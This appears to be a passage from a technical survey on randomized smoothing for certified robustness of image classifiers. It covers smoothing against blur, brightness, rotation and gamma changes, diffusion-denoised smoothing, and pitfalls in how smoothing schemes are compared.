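Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve. The blur's strength α is the variance of that curve. Blurring an image with strength α and then β gives the same result as blurring it once with strength α + β. Li and colleagues call a transformation with this property additive.

1. Draw a random blur strength, blur the image with it, and run the base classifier on the result.
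2. Repeat this 100,000 times and compute a lower confidence bound on ρ, as in Gaussian smoothing.
3. Convert the bound into the largest additional blur that cannot change the answer.

If an attacker has already blurred the image with strength α, every copy has α extra blur. The attack therefore shifts the one-dimensional noise by α, so the general likelihood-ratio method applies.

The calculation is short for exponential noise with mean b. A shift by α multiplies the density by e^(α/b) at every strength above α, and makes strengths below α impossible. The probability of the losing region can therefore rise from 1 − ρ to at most (1 − ρ)e^(α/b), and the answer cannot change as long as

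α < −b·ln(2(1 − ρ)).

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues wanted to certify blur strengths up to 36, where 36 is a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 6 pixels. With b = 10, this requires a ρ above 0.986, which 51.6% of the test images reached. With b = 5, the required ρ is 0.9996, and no images reached it. With b = 20, a ρ of 0.917 is enough, but the stronger blur lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 59.2% to 53.2%, and certified accuracy fell to 48.4%.

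### Noise for strengths that cannot be negative

Exponential noise has the same certified-radius formula as Laplace noise against ℓ1 changes. But Laplace noise of scale b has a standard deviation of 1.41b, while exponential noise with mean b has a standard deviation of only b. At equal standard deviation, exponential noise therefore certifies a radius 1.41 times as large. This is possible because blur strength can't be negative and an attacker can only increase it, so exponential noise, which only adds blur, doesn't need the protection against decreases that Laplace noise provides.

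The folded Gaussian, the absolute value of a Gaussian draw, is another one-sided choice. For all five kinds of noise in the table, each with standard deviation 1, the radius against an increase is the distance from the median to the value the noise stays below with probability ρ.

| ρ | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.35 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
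| Laplace | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1.14 | 2.77 | 4.39 |
| Folded Gaussian | 0.28 | 0.79 | 1.61 | 3.15 | 4.34 |
| Exponential | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 3.91 | 6.21 |

Li and colleagues conclude that exponential noise generally gives the largest radius, but this holds only for majorities ρ above about 0.9. Uniform and folded Gaussian noise do slightly better for smaller majorities. When they tested the three distributions on blur at equal variance, exponential noise had the highest average certified radius on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Averaging favours exponential noise, though, because it gives such large radii to near-unanimous votes.

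*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) compared the same three kinds of noise on zoom blur, the streaks that appear when a camera zooms during the exposure. The results differed between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes). On average, uniform noise was better for small radii and exponential noise for large ones, as expected from the table.

### Brightness combined with contrast

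Two transformations can also combine into one of the same kind without their parameters adding up. Li and colleagues describe a change of contrast and brightness as e^k(x + b), where k sets the contrast and b the brightness. If an attacker uses k and b, and the scheme then draws k′ and b′, the result is a single change with contrast k + k′ and brightness b + e^(−k)b′. The attacker's contrast therefore rescales the random brightness. Li and colleagues first calculate how far ρ can fall under this rescaling, then apply the Gaussian formula with the lower ρ.

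They also treat shifts of the whole image as additive. This is exact if pixels pushed out at one edge return at the opposite edge, but not with the reflection padding they describe, which fills the gap with a mirror image of nearby pixels. With that padding, an image shifted right and then back loses some of its columns.

### Why two rotations are not one

After a rotation, the new pixels fall between the old ones, so the program computes each as a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels. This interpolation slightly blurs the image every time, so rotating an image twice by 15° gives a different result from rotating it once by 30°. Randomly rotating an image that an attacker has already rotated therefore doesn't produce the same images as rotating the original by shifted angles, and a certificate based on random angles alone is invalid.

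Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) proposed a remedy that uses two layers of smoothing. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021) explains how it works. The inner layer adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, so its answer cannot change within a small ℓ2 distance. The outer layer takes a vote of the inner layer's answers on randomly rotated copies of the image. If the interpolation error is smaller than the certified distance, it cannot change any of the votes, and the certificate for the angle holds again.

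The method takes a lot of computation because every vote in the outer layer needs its own set of noisy copies. With 1,000 angles and 1,000 noisy copies of each, the base classifier runs a million times. The program can compute the interpolation error separately for each image or estimate it from the training data, but the estimate gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Fischer's group also darkened the edges of the image and filtered out fine detail to keep the error small.

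### Checking a grid of angles

Li and colleagues do not use random angles for rotation. Their program certifies a range such as −30° to 30° in four steps.

1. Rotate the image to N evenly spaced angles in the range.
2. Certify each rotated image with ordinary Gaussian pixel noise, and let R be the smallest of the N certified ℓ2 radii. All the rotated images must get the same class.
3. Compute an upper limit M on the ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest of the N rotated images.
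4. If M is smaller than R, no angle in the range can change the answer.

Pixel noise can certify the gap between neighbouring angles if the grid is fine enough, though it can't certify a whole degree. Turning the black and white image by 0.05° changes it by 1.5 in ℓ2 norm. Li and colleagues used up to 10,000 votes per angle, which can certify an ℓ2 radius of at most 1.6 at σ = 0.5.

The third step needs a proof, since the distance could peak between any two angles that the program checks. Li and colleagues place a second, finer grid between neighbouring angles, measure the distances there, and add a proven limit on how much the squared distance can change between two points of the finer grid. In one CIFAR-10 setting, they used 556 angles and a finer grid of 200 points between each neighbouring pair. The finer grid takes little compute because the program only rotates the image and doesn't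 classify it. M doesn't depend on the network, so it can be calculated once per image and reused for every network.

To save time, the program stops sampling at an angle as soon as the radius there is certain to exceed M, and abandons an image at the first angle that fails. Certifying an ImageNet picture still took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

Choosing σ involves the same trade-off as in Gaussian smoothing. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 certified 9.8% of images against rotations of up to 30°, σ = 0.5 certified 30.4%, and σ = 1.0 certified 20.0%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 55.6% to 46.2% and then to 32.2% as σ increased.

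### A network that imitates the transformation

A new transformation of this kind needs its own limit on the interpolation error, and zoom blur or pixelation may have no convenient formula to derive one from. Hao and colleagues therefore train a network to imitate the transformation. It encodes the image and the strength separately, adds the two encodings, and turns the sum into an altered image. The smoothing scheme adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the strength and σ₂ to the sum of the encodings. The certified radius for the strength is

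R = Φ⁻¹(ρ)/√(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²).

D measures how far the transformation is from being additive. It is the largest difference, over the range of strengths, between the rate at which the encoding of the altered image changes and the rate at which the encoding of the strength changes. If D is 0, the formula becomes σ₁Φ⁻¹(ρ), as for an additive transformation with Gaussian noise. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.2 and D = 0.4, the radius is 29% smaller than with D = 0.

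Hao and colleagues find D by a numerical search over strengths and directions. If the search misses the maximum, the reported radius will be too large. They also prove that error in the imitation reduces the radius proportionally, but correcting for it is safe only if the error has a known upper limit for the image being certified.

### Certified accuracy

Li and colleagues ran their tests on 500 ImageNet images. The table compares the percentage certified accuracy with the percentage accuracy under the stronger of two attacks that adapt to the classifier. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of unaltered images correctly.

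| Change | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, strength up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Contrast and brightness, ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

Smoothing with noise on the brightness itself certifies 70% of images against the whole brightness range, while plain Gaussian smoothing would certify none at any usual noise level. When the brightness noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, a ρ above 0.84 is enough to certify an image against the whole range.

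For rotation and scaling, the smoothed classifier has a guarantee but little or no practical advantage over an ordinary network. The pixel noise lowers its accuracy so much that the ordinary network withstands rotation attacks about as well and scaling attacks better. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is too weak to fool even an undefended network on ImageNet.

The CIFAR-10 comparison covers more methods. DeepG (2019) computes bounds on the network's output over the whole range of parameters instead of using smoothing. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

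| Change | TSS | GSmooth | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, strength up to 16 | 63.6 | 67.4 | – |
| Contrast and brightness, ±40% each | 82.4 | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| Rotation, ±10° | 70.6 | 65.6 | 62.5 |
| Scaling, ±30% | 58.8 | 54.3 | 0.0 |

TSS does better than GSmooth on transformations for which Li and colleagues derived a specific bound on the interpolation error, but GSmooth handles a wider range of transformations. It certified 44.6% of the images against zoom blur, 45.3% against pixelation and 25.0% against defocus blur. The other methods in the comparison could not certify against any of these three transformations.

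For rotations of up to 30° on CIFAR-10, TSS certified 63.6% of the images, compared with 22% for the two-layer method from Fischer's group and 10.6% for DeepG. On ImageNet, TSS certified 30.4% against any angle in the range, while the two-layer method certified 16%, and only against an attacker who picks the angle at random from a known distribution.

### Factors that multiply

Gamma correction raises every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power γ. A γ below 1 brightens the image and a γ above 1 darkens it. Two corrections in a row multiply their factors, so a γ of 1 leaves the image unchanged. Since the logarithms of the factors add up, one can put Gaussian noise on ln γ and use the ordinary formula. Muravev and Petiushko instead draw the factor from a Rayleigh distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers, scaled to have a median of 1. The answer then cannot change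 as long as

√(ln ρ/ln ½) < γ < √(ln(1 − ρ)/ln ½).

For ρ = 0.9, Rayleigh noise certifies factors from 0.39 to 1.82, while Gaussian noise on ln γ with the same standard deviation, 0.64, certifies factors from 0.44 to 2.27. Rayleigh noise covers more brightening and less darkening. It is equivalent to skewed additive noise on ln γ, so the gain comes from the asymmetry rather than the multiplication itself.

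Muravev and Petiushko trained CIFAR-10 networks with Rayleigh noise and with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise on ln γ. Rayleigh noise did best for small factors but not for all of them, though they plot these results without giving the numbers. Fixing the median of the Rayleigh noise at 1 also fixes its strength, whereas they could vary the strength of the other three. In another test, smoothing added a proof of robustness, but the smoothed classifier withstood actual gamma corrections hardly better than an unsmoothed network trained on gamma-corrected images.

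They also object that such certificates usually assume an idealized image. An ordinary file stores each colour value in 8 bits, and after rounding, two gamma corrections no longer combine exactly into one. Muravev and Petiushko repaired the certificate by adding an inner layer of Gaussian pixel noise, like the one used for rotation, and certified accuracy dropped significantly. Li and colleagues' figures for brightness and contrast may also be too high for real image files, because they assume that no value is cut off at 0 or 1.

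Skewed noise should suit changes of resolution particularly well, because shrinking an image and then enlarging it destroys much more detail than doing the reverse. Muravev and Petiushko also tried to certify resolution changes, but the interpolation error was too large for the inner layer to absorb, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet.

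## How much of a reported gain is due to the smoothing scheme itself?

A reported gain often comes partly from better training, a stronger base classifier or a favourable way of measuring. Yang and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of uniform noise on ImageNet from 25% to 39% at an ℓ1 radius of 4 by changing only the training. Pretrained image models have since improved Gaussian smoothing enough for it to overtake those uniform-noise results at small ℓ1 radii.

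### The effect of training

The table shows how the results of Yang and colleagues on ImageNet change with the noise and with the training, in percent.

| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| Uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| Uniform, stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 39 |

At radius 4.0, replacing Laplace noise with uniform noise added 11 points, and stability training added another 14. The change of noise therefore accounts for only part of the 25-point difference between the top and bottom rows. There are no results for Laplace noise with stability training, so we don't know how much it would have gained. The effect of stability training can differ between schemes, since it lowered the accuracy of splitting noise at small radii.

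Extra data can have a similar effect. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the result for uniform noise was 70% with stability training. Adding unlabelled images or pretraining on ImageNet raised it to 74%.

Training matters just as much for Gaussian noise. In their critique of the average certified radius, Sun and colleagues compared several ways of training CIFAR-10 networks for Gaussian smoothing. The table gives the certified accuracies in percent, all for σ = 0.5 and the same proof. SmoothAdv trains the network on adversarial examples against the smoothed classifier, and CAT-RS uses different training objectives for easy and hard images.

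| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |

CAT-RS gained 15 points at radius 1.0 without changing the noise, while the modified Gaussian noise of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues gained 2 points at that radius.

The certified accuracy of even the simplest Gaussian baseline depends on implementation details. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 25% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.75. Sun and colleagues certified 32.4% with the same basic method, using four noisy copies of each image in every training step.

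The network also has to learn the particular noise it will face. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* reports that networks trained only on clean images had 0% accuracy on at least half of the CIFAR-10 classes with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, likewise found smoothing ineffective without training on noise, and found that this training provides some robustness to attacks even without voting.

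Gao and colleagues prove that above a certain noise level, a network trained on noisy images may no longer be able to fit all its training labels. If the noisy copies of two training images with different labels overlap, no classifier can label all of them correctly. The argument covers both Gaussian and Laplace noise, so every additive scheme faces the same problem, though not necessarily at the same σ.

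Architecture can have an equally large effect. In patch experiments by Salman, Jain and colleagues, replacing a convolutional network with a vision transformer of similar size raised certified accuracy by 13 percentage points under the same voting scheme.

### Denoisers and the Gaussian baseline

Smoothing originally required a new network for each noise level. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman's group instead placed a denoising network in front of an existing classifier. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser counts as part of the base classifier. The group trained its own denoisers, which nearly matched the results of Cohen and colleagues when the group had full access to the classifier, but not when it could only query the classifier.

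*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model to denoise each noisy copy before classifying it. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of Gaussian noise, so it suits Gaussian smoothing particularly well.

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the matching noise level in the diffusion model's schedule. At each level, the model expects an image multiplied by √α, with added noise of variance 1 − α. The right level is the one where (1 − α)/α = σ².
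3. Multiply the noisy image by √α and let the model estimate the clean image in a single pass.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary pretrained classifier.

Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that a single pass gave higher accuracy and saved hundreds of model runs per noisy copy of an image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports ImageNet experiments in which extra denoising steps introduced more randomness and lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

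The table gives the certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, that Carlini and colleagues collected. The third row gives the best result at each radius among networks trained specifically for smoothing.

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Custom denoiser | 33.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| Best special training | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
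| Diffusion denoiser | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

At radius 0.5, the diffusion denoiser improved on the best earlier result by 14 points. Carlini and colleagues claim an advantage up to radius 2.0, but their table has special training slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. At radius 1.5, however, the classifier with the diffusion denoiser was right on 77.1% of unaltered images, compared with 49.8% for the specially trained one. Most users would probably give up 2 points of certified accuracy for that improvement.

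The gain at small radii isn't due to the denoiser alone. The ImageNet classifier had 305 million parameters and the diffusion model had 552 million. For CIFAR-10, the classifier was pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs. With the denoiser, it certified 63.0% of the images at radius 0.5, compared with 57.6% for SmoothAdv and 63.4% for SmoothAdv trained with extra data. Fine-tuning the classifier behind the denoiser raised its result to 65.5%, only about 2 points above the best earlier method with extra data.

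### Gaussian results since 2022

Diffusion denoisers help less at high noise levels. One reason, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), is that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the denoiser's error in estimating the noise. As σ grows, the classifier therefore receives images that look less like its training images. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised images grew steadily with σ.

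Hedayatnia and colleagues' remedy is to train the classifier on the denoiser's worst errors. For each training image, they search for noise that makes the denoised image as misleading as possible, then train on that denoised image. They report new records for robustness to ℓ2 changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines diffusion denoising with networks trained for smoothing. It reports 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 and gives the previous record as 36.0%. However, the table by Carlini and colleagues already listed 39.8% at that radius, so the gain is still large but closer to 13 points than 17.

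Repeating an experiment can also change the results. In Dual Randomized Smoothing, Sun and colleagues used the same ImageNet classifier, diffusion model and number of votes as Carlini and colleagues. With the best fixed σ, they certified 24.0% of the images at radius 2.0, which is 5.5 percentage points lower than Carlini and colleagues reported. That difference is larger than most of the gains claimed for new ℓ2 noise.

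### Uniform noise against the stronger baseline

A Gaussian radius also holds against ℓ1 changes, so the newer results can be compared with those for uniform noise. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Gaussian, diffusion denoiser | 71 | 54 | 38 | 30 | 13 |
| Uniform, stability training | 60 | 55 | 51 | 48 | 43 |

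Gaussian smoothing went from 11 points behind uniform noise at radius 0.5 to 11 points ahead, and it has nearly caught up at radius 1.0. At radius 1.5, DiffSmooth's 53.0% is slightly above the uniform result. At radius 2.0, uniform noise leads the diffusion denoiser by 18 points, even though the uniform-noise network is older and had no pretrained denoiser. Later Gaussian methods may have narrowed that lead.

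On CIFAR-10, uniform noise still gives higher certified accuracy than Gaussian noise at small radii. Using uniform noise and pretraining, Yang and colleagues reached 74% at radius 0.5 and 62% at radius 1.0. The best Gaussian results that Carlini and colleagues list for those radii are 65.5% and 39.8%.

These comparisons are unfair to uniform noise, because standard diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise. The closest equivalent in the experiments on non-Gaussian noise is a denoising layer that Levine and Feizi trained on CIFAR-10 for uniform and splitting noise, without a large pretrained model. A strong denoiser for uniform noise might improve its results as much as diffusion models improved those for Gaussian noise, or it might help less, since networks already handle uniform noise better.

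### The number of votes

Cohen et al. and Yang et al. certified each image with 100,000 votes, while Carlini et al. used 10,000 on ImageNet. The number of votes limits the certified radius more for some kinds of noise than for others. The table gives the largest ℓ1 radius that a unanimous vote can certify when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the failure probability is 0.001.

| Votes | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
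|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Gaussian | 2.46 | 3.20 | 3.81 |
| Laplace | 3.03 | 4.66 | 6.28 |

Cutting the votes from 100,000 to 10,000 lowers this ceiling by 26% for Laplace noise, 16% for Gaussian noise and almost nothing for uniform noise. Using fewer votes also partly explains the diffusion denoiser's weak result at radius 3.0. With σ = 1, an image can be certified at that radius only if at most three of 10,000 votes go to other classes, compared with about a hundred of 100,000.

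The failure probability matters much less. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the Gaussian ceiling for 100,000 votes from 3.81 to only 3.91. But including the runner-up's share of the votes in the formula for the radius can matter. According to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, this helps most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over many classes. A new scheme that counts the runner-up will therefore look better than a baseline that doesn't, even if its noise is no better.

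Radii also depend on the scale of the pixel values. Carlini and colleagues used diffusion models whose pixel values range from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1. This doubles every radius, so they halved their radii to make them comparable.

### Cheaper certificates with weaker guarantees

Some methods reduce the number of runs by predicting the certified radius, which can give a useful estimate but not a certificate. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) compares such predictions with radii from sampling. For σ = 0.25 and 0.5, the prediction was too large for 19 to 23% of the test images, by about 30% on average.

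*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a test that takes little compute and has a guarantee about its error rate. The test can be as simple as approving an image when the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. The method uses a calibration set of unlabelled images, like those the system will receive, to choose a threshold strict enough that false approvals stay rare even under attack. A false approval means approving an altered image whose predicted class differs from that of the original.

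In one version, the calibration uses a single noisy copy of each image and relies on the Gaussian bound. Suppose the false approval limit is 5%, σ is 0.5 and the attacker can change an image by up to 0.14 in ℓ2 norm. An attack of that size can raise a false approval rate of 2.7% to at most 5%, so the threshold has to keep the rate on the noisy calibration images below about 2.7%.

The table compares the method with ordinary smoothing on ImageNet for these settings. The certified share includes images the classifier gets wrong. The fallback version runs the full certificate only on images that the low-compute test rejects.

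| Method | Certified share, % | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.1 | 2,000 |
| Cheap test | 56.1 | 51 |
| Cheap test with fallback | 72.4 | 829 |

The test takes one run, but choosing the class by majority vote takes another 50. The fallback version certifies slightly more images than ordinary smoothing because some images pass the one-run test but fail full certification.

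The guarantee is weaker because it is marginal, meaning it limits the error rate over many inputs but not the chance of error on any particular one. If 5% of the inputs belong to one class, every image in that class could be open to attack and still be approved without breaking the 5% limit. The rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can lead to more errors. An ordinary smoothing certificate applies to the individual image, with a small probability of failure. The radius of 0.14 is also small, so the speedup doesn't carry over directly to the larger radii in most comparisons.

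### How averages distort a comparison

Comparing smoothing schemes by average certified radius can change which one looks best. A classifier that always answers "cat" on CIFAR-10 is equally useless whichever noise is used, but with a standard deviation of 1 and 100,000 votes, its average ℓ1 radius is 0.17 under uniform noise, 0.38 under Gaussian noise and 0.63 under Laplace noise.

The number of votes can also reverse a ranking. Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes and Gaussian noise of σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same class, while the other is right on every image with ρ = 0.9. The constant classifier has the larger average radius with 50 votes (0.565 against 0.544) and 200 votes (0.913 against 0.909), but the smaller one with 100 votes (0.750 against 0.756).

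This has influenced research on Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues examined 13 papers published at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them changed the base classifier and claimed a record, and seven of those ten based the claim only on the average radius. In the training comparison above, CAT-RS has a higher average radius than plain training on noisy images (0.757 against 0.562), but its accuracy on unaltered images is 6 points lower. Sun and colleagues point out that a face recognition system could have a high average radius and still fail to learn some people's faces.

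The volume of a scheme's certified region can be just as misleading when the region is not a ball. Relative gains can also mislead. Sun and colleagues report a 17.1% advantage for Dual Randomized Smoothing over an earlier scheme on ImageNet at radius 1.0, which is an increase from 41.0% to 48.0%, or 7 percentage points.

### Uneven losses between classes

Overall accuracy doesn't show how unevenly smoothing affects the classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* measured the unevenness on CIFAR-10, using networks trained with Gaussian noise of the same strength as in the test.

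| σ | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class, % | 67.8 | 55.4 | 42.4 | 20.8 | 5.4 |
| Accuracy on the best class, % | 93.4 | 89.2 | 81.9 | 72.8 | 53.2 |

At σ = 1, one network classified 68% of ships correctly but only 22% of cats. The average radius among correctly classified images still grew with σ, from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3. A comparison limited to those images would therefore favour noise that leaves almost no correctly classified images in some classes.

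The losses are uneven because smoothing shrinks some decision regions, the parts of the input space where the classifier returns a given class. Suppose the input has one feature, and the base classifier returns class A between −0.5 and 0.5 and class B elsewhere. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.7, the smoothed classifier returns A only between about −0.24 and 0.24. Once σ exceeds 0.74, it never returns A, because even at the centre most noisy copies fall outside the region.

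In this example, class A also disappears under other noise, at a σ of 0.58 for uniform noise and 1.02 for Laplace noise, so noise distributions with the same standard deviation can cause different amounts of distortion. The example doesn't predict accuracy on images, where uniform noise did far better than Gaussian noise in the published figures. But it suggests that comparisons should include the accuracy for each class.

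Training on noise doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* proves this for an example in which one class lies between inputs of the other, most of which are on one side. As the training noise increases, the decision region of one class expands, and the gap between the two classes' accuracies widens.

### A fair test

A fair comparison of two smoothing schemes would meet these conditions:

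- **Threat model:** both schemes face the same attacker, on the same images, at the same resolution and pixel scale.
- **Base classifier:** both use the same architecture, pretrained models and extra data, as far as the schemes allow.
- **Training:** both get the same computing budget, and each network is trained for its own noise with the method that suits it best.
- **Noise level:** the researchers tune it separately for each scheme, over a range wide enough that the best value is not at the edge, and with the same number of settings.
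- **Certification:** both use the same number of votes and failure probability, and both count the runner-up or neither does. An exact count is allowed, but its effect is reported separately.
- **Results:** the researchers publish the whole curve for each noise level, including accuracy on unaltered images, together with the cost per image and the variation between training runs.

Li and colleagues separate certification methods from training methods in their survey. A comparison can do the same by testing each certificate with each kind of training. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* doesn't report every combination for ℓ1 changes, because its main table shows stability training only for uniform noise.

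The table lists how the main comparisons depart from a fair test.

| Comparison | Main departure |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: other spherical noise and Gaussian, ℓ2 | Results only in plots |
| Yang and colleagues: uniform and other noise, ℓ1 | Wider range of σ for uniform noise |
| Levine and Feizi: splitting and uniform, ℓ1 | Runner-up counted only for splitting |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues: modified Gaussian, ℓ2 | Networks trained only on ordinary Gaussian noise |
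| Jia and colleagues: ablation and Gaussian, ℓ0 | No σ above 1, and only one setting for ablation |
| Sun and colleagues: σ per image and fixed σ, ℓ2 | Classifier fine-tuned only for σ per image |

None of these comparisons meets every condition. Among those that change the shape of the noise, Yang and colleagues' comes closest for ℓ2 changes. They trained a network for each distribution, tuned the strength of the noise, and found a tie. Their ℓ1 comparison is fair up to a radius of about 1.0, beyond which the wider range of σ may favour uniform noise. Levine and Feizi used the same training and noise levels for both of their schemes, but they compared splitting to uniform noise rather than Gaussian noise.

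The departures in the ablation experiment are unlikely to change its outcome, because ablation led by more than 37 points at every radius on ImageNet.

Sun and colleagues also tested Dual Randomized Smoothing without fine-tuning, so it used the same pretrained classifier as the fixed-noise baseline. This version meets nearly all the conditions, although the network that chooses σ still needs extra training. On ImageNet, it certified 54.6% at radius 0.5 and 40.4% at 1.0, while a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% and 52.4%. However, both schemes use Gaussian noise. The table includes no comparison between Gaussian noise and another noise shape in which both sides use a large pretrained classifier.
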